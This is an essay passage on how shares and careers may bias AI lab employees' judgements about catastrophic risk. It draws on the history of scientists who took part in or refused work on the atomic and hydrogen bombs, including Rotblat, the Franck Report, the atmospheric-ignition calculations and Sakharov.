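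Anthropic has to speak to investors as well as the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its share registration as downplaying both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Hubinger, however, has publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. Like the advisers in the coin experiment, an organisation can tell an audience something different from what its members privately believe.

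### What a motive can discredit

None of this refutes the risk-reduction argument. Amodei's shares have no bearing on whether rivals copy good safety practices, as he claims, and anyone can look for evidence that they do. Karpf's observation that Amodei runs the leading company gives readers a reason to check the claim carefully. Motive matters more when a speaker asks for trust. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, and because readers can't inspect that feeling, they have to consider what might have shaped it.

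Marks's remark that more senior staff are more worried seems to count against the idea that shares make people complacent about the danger (premise 1), since senior staff usually hold more shares. But it doesn't show whether shares bias their view of premise 3, the claim that the lab reduces the danger, where bias would do more damage. Somebody can be frightened of AI and still overrate how much their own company reduces the danger, and the greater the danger seems, the more important a careful lab will look to the people who run it.

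Careers and friendships can bias critics too. A campaigner who has spent years warning about AI companies would lose standing by announcing that one of them makes the world safer. The person who wanted lab staff to plan for social pressure said the same applied to pessimists, but thought it reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when their company's product might destroy the world. Critics also usually have less money at stake, since few stand to make $10 million from being believed. A technical problem can also bias people, by being so attractive that they want a reason to work on it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, later called a hydrogen bomb design "technically sweet".

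Self-selection may explain more of the agreement inside a lab than pay does. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider the question honestly and 300 decide that Anthropic lowers the risk. If only those 300 apply for jobs there, everyone at the company will believe premise 3 even though money swayed nobody. Resignations have the same effect, because people who change their minds, as Coxon may have done, leave. An outsider should therefore give little weight to the staff's agreement, even if each of them judged honestly and was paid in cash.

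People can allow for bias without knowing its size by asking how large an error would reverse their conclusion. In the example of the careful lab, an error of one or two percentage points in estimating the rivals' reaction is enough. But suppose a lab had an even chance of being first and a risk of only 2%, against 20% for its rivals. By the same formula, its entry would lower the total risk unless it raised the rivals' risk by more than 18 points, so a badly biased employee could still be right that the lab makes catastrophe less likely.

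### Remedies

Disclosure is usually the first remedy companies and regulators try for conflicts of interest, and *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, finds it in virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm they cause. An employee who writes about AI risk should mention their shares because readers are entitled to know, but the coin and house experiments give little reason to expect disclosure to improve the advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, also finds that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

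More evidence supports changing the incentive. In the coin experiment, advisers paid for accuracy gave advice within a dollar of their private estimates. A lab cannot pay its staff for accurate estimates of extinction risk, since nobody could score them in time, but it can remove financial incentives that bias those estimates. It could pay safety staff in cash rather than shares, matching their colleagues' total pay so that the jobs remain attractive. Employees who already have shares can sell them as soon as the rules allow and put the money into something less dependent on AI. Neither step removes the fear of losing a good job or the influence of colleagues.

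Judges commonly recuse themselves, leaving a decision to people without a stake in it. The experiments described here did not test recusal, and it would be hard to arrange at a company where nearly everyone owns shares, because the decision to stop training a model would have to go to someone outside. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust for such purposes, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, who have the most to lose from a halt, can together overrule it.

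An employee working alone can use the most successful method from the bargaining experiments, which is to write down the weaknesses of their own case before making the estimate. Carlsmith did something close to this when he published the objections to his decision. However, the students in the experiments had all the relevant facts in a 27-page file, and the exercise only made them look at the ones they had neglected. An employee cannot learn from it how rivals will react.

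It would also help to record predictions before taking the job. Someone who joins because they expect rivals to copy the lab's precautions could write down which precautions, by what date, and what they will do if it does not happen, then give a copy to friends outside the company. This would not make the first estimate less biased, but it would make it harder to revise the reasons for staying each time one of them failed. Others could also compare what the person believed before joining with what they believed two years later, which would help separate self-selection from the influence of the job. Carlsmith is unusually easy to check in this way because he published many of his views before he joined.

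Some of the most important conditions are hard to write down. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in an interview that he could not name a level of capability at which he would stop. If he saw concrete signs that a very powerful AI meant harm, he would want no part in it. In less clear cases he would ask what a pause could accomplish, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement. Bias is hardest to detect in judgements of this kind, so an employee who expects to face one could at least decide in advance whom to consult, including people outside the industry.

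Outside assessors hold no shares in the company and are not colleagues of its staff, but they can come to depend on it in other ways. Cain recalls how accountants and bank analysts failed investors in Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after overstating its profits. Its auditor did not expose the errors, at a time when many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts following the company still recommended its shares, while banks were earning large fees from it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators' estimates will deserve more trust than the staff's if the company cannot choose which findings they publish, and if they do not need its money or hope to work there later.

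## The atomic bomb: when the reason for taking part lapses

The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb had a stronger case than most people who make the risk-reduction argument, because the rival they feared was Nazi Germany. German scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus that makes a bomb possible, at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. The United States later set up the Manhattan Project to build such a bomb first. Germany turned out not to be building one, but the project continued.

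The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had the idea of an atomic bomb early in 1939 and at first tried to forget it. The Independent quotes his fear "that someone would put the idea into practice"; it did not occur to him that he would do so himself. That spring he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalls that it took him months to find a justification for working on the bomb. His justification was that if Hitler had the bomb, the threat of retaliation might deter him from using it.

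In August 1939 Rotblat asked his former professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on the bomb. Wertenstein found no mistake in his rough calculations and left the choice to him, but said that he would not do such work himself. Germany's conquest of Poland a few weeks later convinced Rotblat to do it. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused to take any part in the project.

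Rotblat's version of premise 3 required only that the Allies have a bomb by the time Germany did, not that they be more careful than the Germans. If Germany was not going to have one, there was no German nuclear attack to deter.

### News from Germany

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He saw how much money, labour and industry the Americans needed to build a bomb. He concluded that Germany, already stretched by the war, was very unlikely to build one, but he stayed because he could not be sure.

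In March, at dinner with the Chadwicks, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat does not vouch for the exact words but is sure of the meaning. The Soviets were allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race after the war. In October Rotblat learned from Chadwick of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he decided to leave.

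Groves himself became convinced that Germany had no bomb only in late November or early December 1944, after the Alsos mission, which hunted for German nuclear research behind the advancing armies, had found conclusive proof. His biographer, Stan Norris, gives this date in a comment on Wellerstein's (2012) essay *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, and adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the fear of a German bomb lasted until the final day of the war in Europe, according to *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). These scientists' reason for joining the project had lapsed months before they knew it.

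Before Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, Chadwick warned him that the security service had a dossier in which it accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Glover thought that refusing on principle might make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, but Rotblat's colleagues did not know that he had refused. The public heard the story only in 1985. Coxon, by contrast, was free to publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic.

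Rotblat's departure may not have been entirely his own choice. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and Groves did not want people who knew how to build the bomb to scatter around the world after the war. A diplomatic row over French scientists then gave Chadwick a reason to remove all non-British members from his team. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick thought having Rotblat back in Liverpool would benefit British physics. He calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble". For some years afterwards, Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

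If Brown is right, Rotblat gave up less by leaving than the usual story suggests. Whatever other motives he had, Rotblat's argument is no weaker, because deterrence was no longer a reason to take part for anyone who had relied on it.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues, then and later, why they had not left too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. These scientists thought they should join the debate about its use only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to help prevent its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

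Rotblat had left the project and was writing forty years later, so he may have been unfair to those who stayed. But some of them were just as hard on themselves. Shortly before his death, Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he had paid little attention to moral questions during the war. He said that he and his colleagues began to think about them only when the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps a little earlier.

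Neither man describes deciding to stay after hearing the news about Germany, and they seem never to have reconsidered taking part. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)* points to features of Los Alamos that made it easy not to, such as secrecy, isolation from outsiders, admiration for the leaders and a sense of urgency.

Scientists who meant to speak up after the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, waited until very late in the process. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, three weeks after the test. By finishing the work first, the scientists also gave up whatever bargaining power they had while the government still needed them.

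The war with Japan was the best reason for staying. The Allies planned to invade on 1 November and expected massive loss of life, so a scientist who believed the bomb would end the war sooner had a reason to stay that did not depend on Germany. But this is no longer the risk-reduction argument. Byers notes that everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so the Allies were not racing it to build one. People who had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb were now staying so that their own side could use one. Some of them would have joined for that purpose and had no cause to leave, but Rotblat would not have, and already being at Los Alamos did not make that purpose a better reason for him.

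### After Germany's surrender

The government had never shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it if it failed to explode. In March 1945, according to a memo by Groves that Byers quotes, he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves warned that wavering would ruin everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

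Szilard tried to have the matter reconsidered. In the spring of 1945 he wrote a memo about the dangers of a nuclear-armed world, and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took his memo to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that possessing the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. Byrnes's view makes Groves's dinner remark to Rotblat a little easier to believe, although Byrnes spoke a year later.

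On 11 June, five weeks after Germany surrendered, a committee at the Chicago laboratory finished the Franck Report. James Franck chaired the committee, and Szilard was one of its seven members. They called their fear of Germany "the compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast, and said this was why the people who had started the work were now reluctant to see the bomb used.

The Franck Report also forecast an arms race. It argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore would protect the United States for more than a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Having more bombs would not make the country safe either, because an enemy afraid of falling behind might strike first. Without an international agreement, the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb.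 Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues argued against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. They thought such an attack would destroy the trust an agreement required, and that if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay the arms race by keeping other countries unsure whether the bomb worked. The second argument was weaker than they knew, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. They preferred to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They did not rule out using it on Japan after that, with international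 approval and perhaps after an ultimatum.

Four leading physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the Interim Committee. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, but that military use might help the cause of peace. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, also thought that the United States should do everything it could to keep nuclear weapons away from totalitarian governments. In 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs. He therefore had a reason for building them that still applied after Germany's defeat.

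Historians still argue about whether the bombs were needed to end the war without an invasion. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without them, and probably before 1 November. This estimate was made after the war and did not include how many people would have died in the extra months of bombing and blockade.

In July Szilard drafted a petition to President Harry Truman, and 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed it. They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack, the original reason for the project, had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to consider his moral responsibilities. Szilard asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists should stay out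 of the matter, and nobody there signed. The petition went up the chain of command but did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, opinion differed considerably from the government's plan. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender with the fewest Allied deaths. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan first, and full use only if Japan did not surrender. About a quarter preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese witnesses, and 13% opposed any use in combat. A majority would thus have accepted an attack in the end, though most of that majority wanted a demonstration first.

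Franck's committee could give its warning because its members had stayed in the project and knew what it was building. This supports Carlsmith's claim that insiders can do useful things that outsiders cannot. But the report, the petition and Rotblat's silent departure all failed to change the decision.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists also had to consider whether the bomb might destroy the world by accident. In 1942 Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which releases energy. That energy could heat the air nearby and make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere.

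Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Compton, then his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found such a reaction incredibly unlikely, which quickly satisfied Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski later made more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

The fullest known version is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026) explains it. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Most of the loss is escaping radiation, which electrons give off when nuclei deflect them. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, for example, that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy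 and that each fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. Even so, the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains at every temperature.

That narrow margin applied only at temperatures of billions of degrees. To start the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature, and the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of about a hundred million. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, electrons would also lose energy to light, which was a further safeguard.

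The report still ends cautiously. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument is complex and good experimental data are lacking. In 1979 scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

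The well-known figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below that figure. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition at all. The 1946 calculation could not have produced either figure, because it compares rates of energy gain and loss and does not yield a probability. The remaining doubt was whether the calculation was wrong, and nobody seems to have estimated how likely that was.

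If Compton did set a threshold of three in a million for the chance of killing everyone, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI is over 30,000 times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's threshold amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue while others studied the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. There is no sign that they asked an elected official to decide. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so by her account even the German danger justified only a tiny risk. By the time of the test that danger had passed, and any remaining risk needed a new justification. Bethe would have replied that there was none left to justify. He told Horgan that the thought of igniting the atmosphere never crossed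 his mind at Trinity. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior advisers, was less sure. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has used the story as a warning about AI. In his version, the scientists tested the bomb even though they thought it might ignite the atmosphere, and he fears that competition with China will lead to similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that physicists had answered Teller's question before the test. This correction makes the comparison worse for the AI labs, because the physicists could use known laws of nature to work out whether the disaster was possible, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

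### How the case differs from AI

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb could lapse because it concerned one enemy and one weapon. A frontier lab's reason usually refers to any competitor that would be less careful, so it still holds when a particular rival drops out. Similarly, after 1945 the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the reason for building more bombs. An AI researcher who wants to notice when the reason for taking part no longer holds would have to say which rivals it depends on and what they would have to do to end it.

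The bomb's makers also worked during a war that was killing people every day, which gave them a reason to hurry and little time to reflect. AI companies compete in peacetime, and their deadlines are largely commercial. Their employees can resign without being accused of spying, so they have less excuse for failing to reconsider, though Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee that he "would not behave in the same way" in another war.

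The government directed the Manhattan Project, and the president had the final say. A scientist who disagreed with a decision had almost no influence over it, but could say that an elected government had made it. At a frontier AI lab, executives make many of the decisions. Senior staff may be able to change those decisions, and if they do not try, they carry more of the responsibility than the scientists did.

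Finally, the bomb was a weapon, and it worked as intended when it killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Once Germany was out of the race, someone who had joined only to deter Hitler could find little else to justify the work unless they were willing to see the bomb used or kept as a threat. The main exception was a distant hope for nuclear power. AI, by contrast, has many peaceful uses. If every reckless rival disappeared, a researcher at a frontier lab could still point to medicine, science or economic growth, and might not notice that their original reason had gone. Carlsmith could not do this consistently, because he has ruled out those benefits as a justification.

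## The hydrogen bomb: opposing, refusing and joining in two countries

In the autumn of 1949, many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb had to decide whether to help build a far more powerful one. Their country was at peace, and they knew of no use for the new weapon in medicine or industry. Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light* that almost no scientist had questioned building the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. This time, the mere possibility of the weapon started an argument about ethics.

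The Soviet Union's first atomic test forced the United States to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. After an American plane picked up radioactive debris from the test in September, some scientists and politicians argued that the country should build the bomb, which they called the Super, as fast as it could.

### A bomb with no built-in limit

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release energy. Once fusion starts, adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger. Deuterium is cheap, so the bomb's size is limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

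Bethe (1950) explained the hydrogen bomb's effects to the public in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, assuming a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so it would rise from one mile to ten. The radius of lethal burns grows faster, with the square root, and would reach 20 miles or more. One such bomb could destroy almost all of greater New York, Moscow or London.

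A bomb with a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb has ten times the destructive radius, so it devastates only a hundred times the area. A thousand separate Hiroshima bombs would devastate ten times as much area as that single bomb. The military case for the Super was therefore weaker than its power suggests. Few military targets are 20 miles across, but large cities are, and opponents concluded that the Super was mainly a weapon for killing civilians.

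Some people saw no new moral question. The mathematician John von Neumann thought no weapon could be too large. Even Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, who opposed the Super, saw no moral difference between x and y times x. Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Buckley's point has some merit, because enough atomic bombs can also destroy every city in a country. But a commander can aim an atomic bomb at a naval base away from a city, while a bomb that burns people 20 miles away makes it much harder to spare the city.

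### The advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

The committee opposed the Super but supported other work on nuclear weapons. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and supported a "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its power. It estimated that the Super had a better than even chance of working within five years. But all eight members hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, and none wanted the United States to take the lead in developing it. They agreed that it would be wrong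 at that moment to commit the country to an all-out effort, but were divided over whether a promise not to build it should depend on what the Soviet Union did.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and Buckley, signed a majority annex in favour of an unconditional promise. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but their argument did not depend on this. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore thought premise 3 was false even if premise 2 was true. Relying on atomic retaliation fits awkwardly with their moral objection, because it would also kill a vast number of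 civilians.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing" because its destructive power had no limit, so its existence alone endangered all of humanity. They wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing such a weapon, and to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build one. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because instruments outside the Soviet Union could probably detect a test. If another country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs to retaliate with.

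The two men who used the most absolute moral language favoured the more conditional policy. Galison and Bernstein conclude that Fermi reluctantly thought America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. Anyone who believes that building the weapon is evil but might be required has to accept that doing an evil thing can be necessary.

The Commission's five members then voted three to two against development. Their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent President Truman their views in the memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. The members agreed that the Soviets could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the Americans. Henry Smyth, in the majority, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. The dissenters, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, also wanted to talk to Moscow first, but secretly, and to build the bomb if the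 talks failed.

### Teller's case and Truman's decision

Teller had promoted the hydrogen bomb since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could at most delay it by some years. He called moral opposition a fallacy. He thought international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger. After the Soviet atomic test, he warned that America's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first.

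Teller had a personal reason to fear Stalin. In 1938, Soviet police jailed his friend Lev Landau, an excellent physicist who had once been an ardent Communist, as Gorelik (2020) explains in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*. Teller concluded that Stalin's dictatorship was not much better than Hitler's. If Gorelik is right, Teller had much the same reason to work on the hydrogen bomb as Rotblat had to work on the atomic one.

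The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went further and told a senator that the Soviets might already be ahead. One of their reasons was that Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading authority on light elements, was Russian. But Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project almost four years earlier.

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. By the time they reported, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. He met the three men for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, writing in The New York Review of Books (1982), Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he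 said that in that case there was no choice.

Truman's question covered only part of premise 2. He did not ask whether the Soviets would go ahead if he offered them an agreement, or whether Americans would be safer with the bomb. Bundy thinks Truman decided correctly on the evidence he had, but regrets that nobody showed him a third option. He thinks Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing one, a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban could have worked without inspection, because no country could know it had the weapon until it tested one. But the committee had agreed to keep its advice secret, so Fermi and Rabi did not campaign for their idea, and there is no sign that anyone asked them to develop it.

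### How opponents came to take part

Teller had hoped to recruit Bethe in October 1949, and Bethe seriously considered it but decided against it after long talks with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf agreed that even if America won a war with hydrogen bombs, the remaining world would not be one they wanted to preserve. In his 1950 article he argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about Soviet methods, so Americans would discredit their own cause by resorting to mass slaughter. After Truman's announcement, he led twelve physicists in a public appeal for a promise never to use the bomb first.

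Bethe started work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began in June. He later said he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible, which would have made both countries safer. He also thought someone else would do the work if he did not, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. Glover's weapons scientist makes the first of these two points, and Carlsmith says something like the second about working at Anthropic. Bethe was not entirely comfortable with his reasoning, and said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

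In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of any size. Bethe had taken part partly because he hoped to prove the bomb impossible. The discovery ended that hope but strengthened another of his reasons, since Soviet physicists might now find the same design. He carried on and came to play an important role in developing the bomb, according to the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*.

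Oppenheimer changed his mind several times. In 1944 he recommended working on the Super after the war. In September 1945 he sat on a panel that opposed it, and Compton wrote for the panel that they would prefer defeat in war to winning with such a weapon. From 1947 Oppenheimer uneasily supported slow research. On 21 October 1949 he wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the majority annex.

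He gave up his opposition in June 1951, when he learned of the new design. He testified in 1954 that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, but the 1951 one was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". In his account, the only problems left were the military, political and human ones of what to do with the bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which objected that the Super might become a weapon of genocide. A design that was likely to work should have worried him more.

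The reason he gave was closer to the scientific curiosity that had kept some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos. He could have answered instead that the choice had changed, since Truman had already ordered the work and the Soviets might find the design too.

Technical attraction does not explain all the reversals. Fermi and Compton also opposed the Super in 1945 but supported it by 1947 or 1948, before there was a workable design. Galison and Bernstein attribute this largely to the Cold War and the failure of talks on international control. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe recalls that Soviet conduct in those talks made many wartime scientists willing to return to weapons work, at least part-time.

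### The Soviet physicists

People still disagree about why Kapitsa left the Soviet project. He joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb in August 1945. That autumn he complained to Stalin that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, did not respect scientists. He also objected to copying the American method when there might be a cheaper one. He asked to leave, and Stalin released him in December.

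Some admirers have seen this as a refusal to make weapons of mass destruction. Kapitsa raised no moral objection in his letters, but this is weak evidence that he had none, because telling Stalin that building the bomb was wrong would have been reckless. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, recalled that Kapitsa turned down military work in the 1950s as well and gave its secrecy as his reason.

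Landau did calculations for the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs because he was afraid of returning to prison, from which Kapitsa had persuaded the authorities to release him in 1939. When Stalin died in 1953, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid and would stop. In 1957 the secret police recorded him calling the country's leaders "fascists from head to toe". According to another colleague's recollections, published by Science for Peace, Landau often said in the 1960s that physicists had "saved the world from war". If both reports are accurate, Landau thought that he had helped to arm a fascist government and that doing so had prevented war.

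Igor Tamm and his former student Andrei Sakharov were much more willing. Sakharov had twice refused to join the nuclear project, and in 1948 the authorities assigned him to Tamm's group without giving him a choice, according to sakharov.space, a website about his life. But he and Tamm came to believe the work was necessary, because the world would not be safe while one country had a monopoly on such weapons.

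An argument from parity gives whichever side is behind a reason to build. In 1948 that was the Soviet Union, which did not yet have even an atomic bomb. The same argument gave Americans a reason to build a hydrogen bomb only if the Soviets were going to have one anyway.

Sakharov later doubted his own reasoning, writing that he had unwittingly been "creating an illusory world to justify myself". The biologist Max Perutz is harsher in the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, describing him as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in making ever deadlier weapons for twenty years. Sakharov once proposed a giant nuclear torpedo for destroying ports. In the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, he recalls that a rear admiral found such mass killing repugnant, and that he felt ashamed and never discussed the project with anyone else.

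By then Sakharov was also worried about radioactive fallout from tests. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. Much of the harm would come from carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of years. Bethe had written in 1950 that carbon-14 was unlikely to become dangerous, because a substance that decays so slowly gives off only weak radiation. But Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk, and added up these risks over the world's population for thousands of years. By his estimate, the roughly 50 megatons already tested would harm or kill about 500,000 people.

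Nobody could notice the harm to any one person, just as nobody could notice the loss of a single bean to Glover's bandits. The estimate depends on the assumption that no dose is safe, which is difficult to test because the effects of very small doses are too rare to detect reliably.

Sakharov asked the government to stop unnecessary tests while he continued to design bombs. According to CEPA's *Sakharov a Russian Hero for Our Time*, he begged Khrushchev to cancel the largest test in history, arguing that deterrence did not require it. Officials told him that he understood nothing about politics and that Americans respected only strength, according to Partisan Review (1992). His failure left him feeling "impotence and fright". He may have had more influence on the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. He had urged his minister to accept a ban that did not cover underground tests, but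 nobody knows how much his advice mattered.

### What refusal could cost

Bethe, Weisskopf and Placzek all turned Teller down in 1949 and kept their careers. American scientists risked more by giving unwelcome advice from a powerful position than by refusing to join. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing. Many of the charges concerned his past Communist associations, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

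Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces some of the questioning. Oppenheimer first suggested that his committee had opposed only a rushed commitment to the Super, then conceded that the annex he signed "opposed the program". He said that Seaborg had not given an opinion before the meeting, but had to retract this when the government's lawyer produced a letter from Seaborg. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, set aside the charge about the hydrogen bomb but wrote that official advisers should sincerely believe in having the strongest possible offensive forces. By that standard, a scientist could lose access for honestly giving the advice of October 1949.

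Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* notes that the American government has since acknowledged that the process was unfair. Supporting the bomb also had consequences, though less severe ones. Many American physicists shunned Teller after he testified that he would feel more secure if the government did not consult Oppenheimer.

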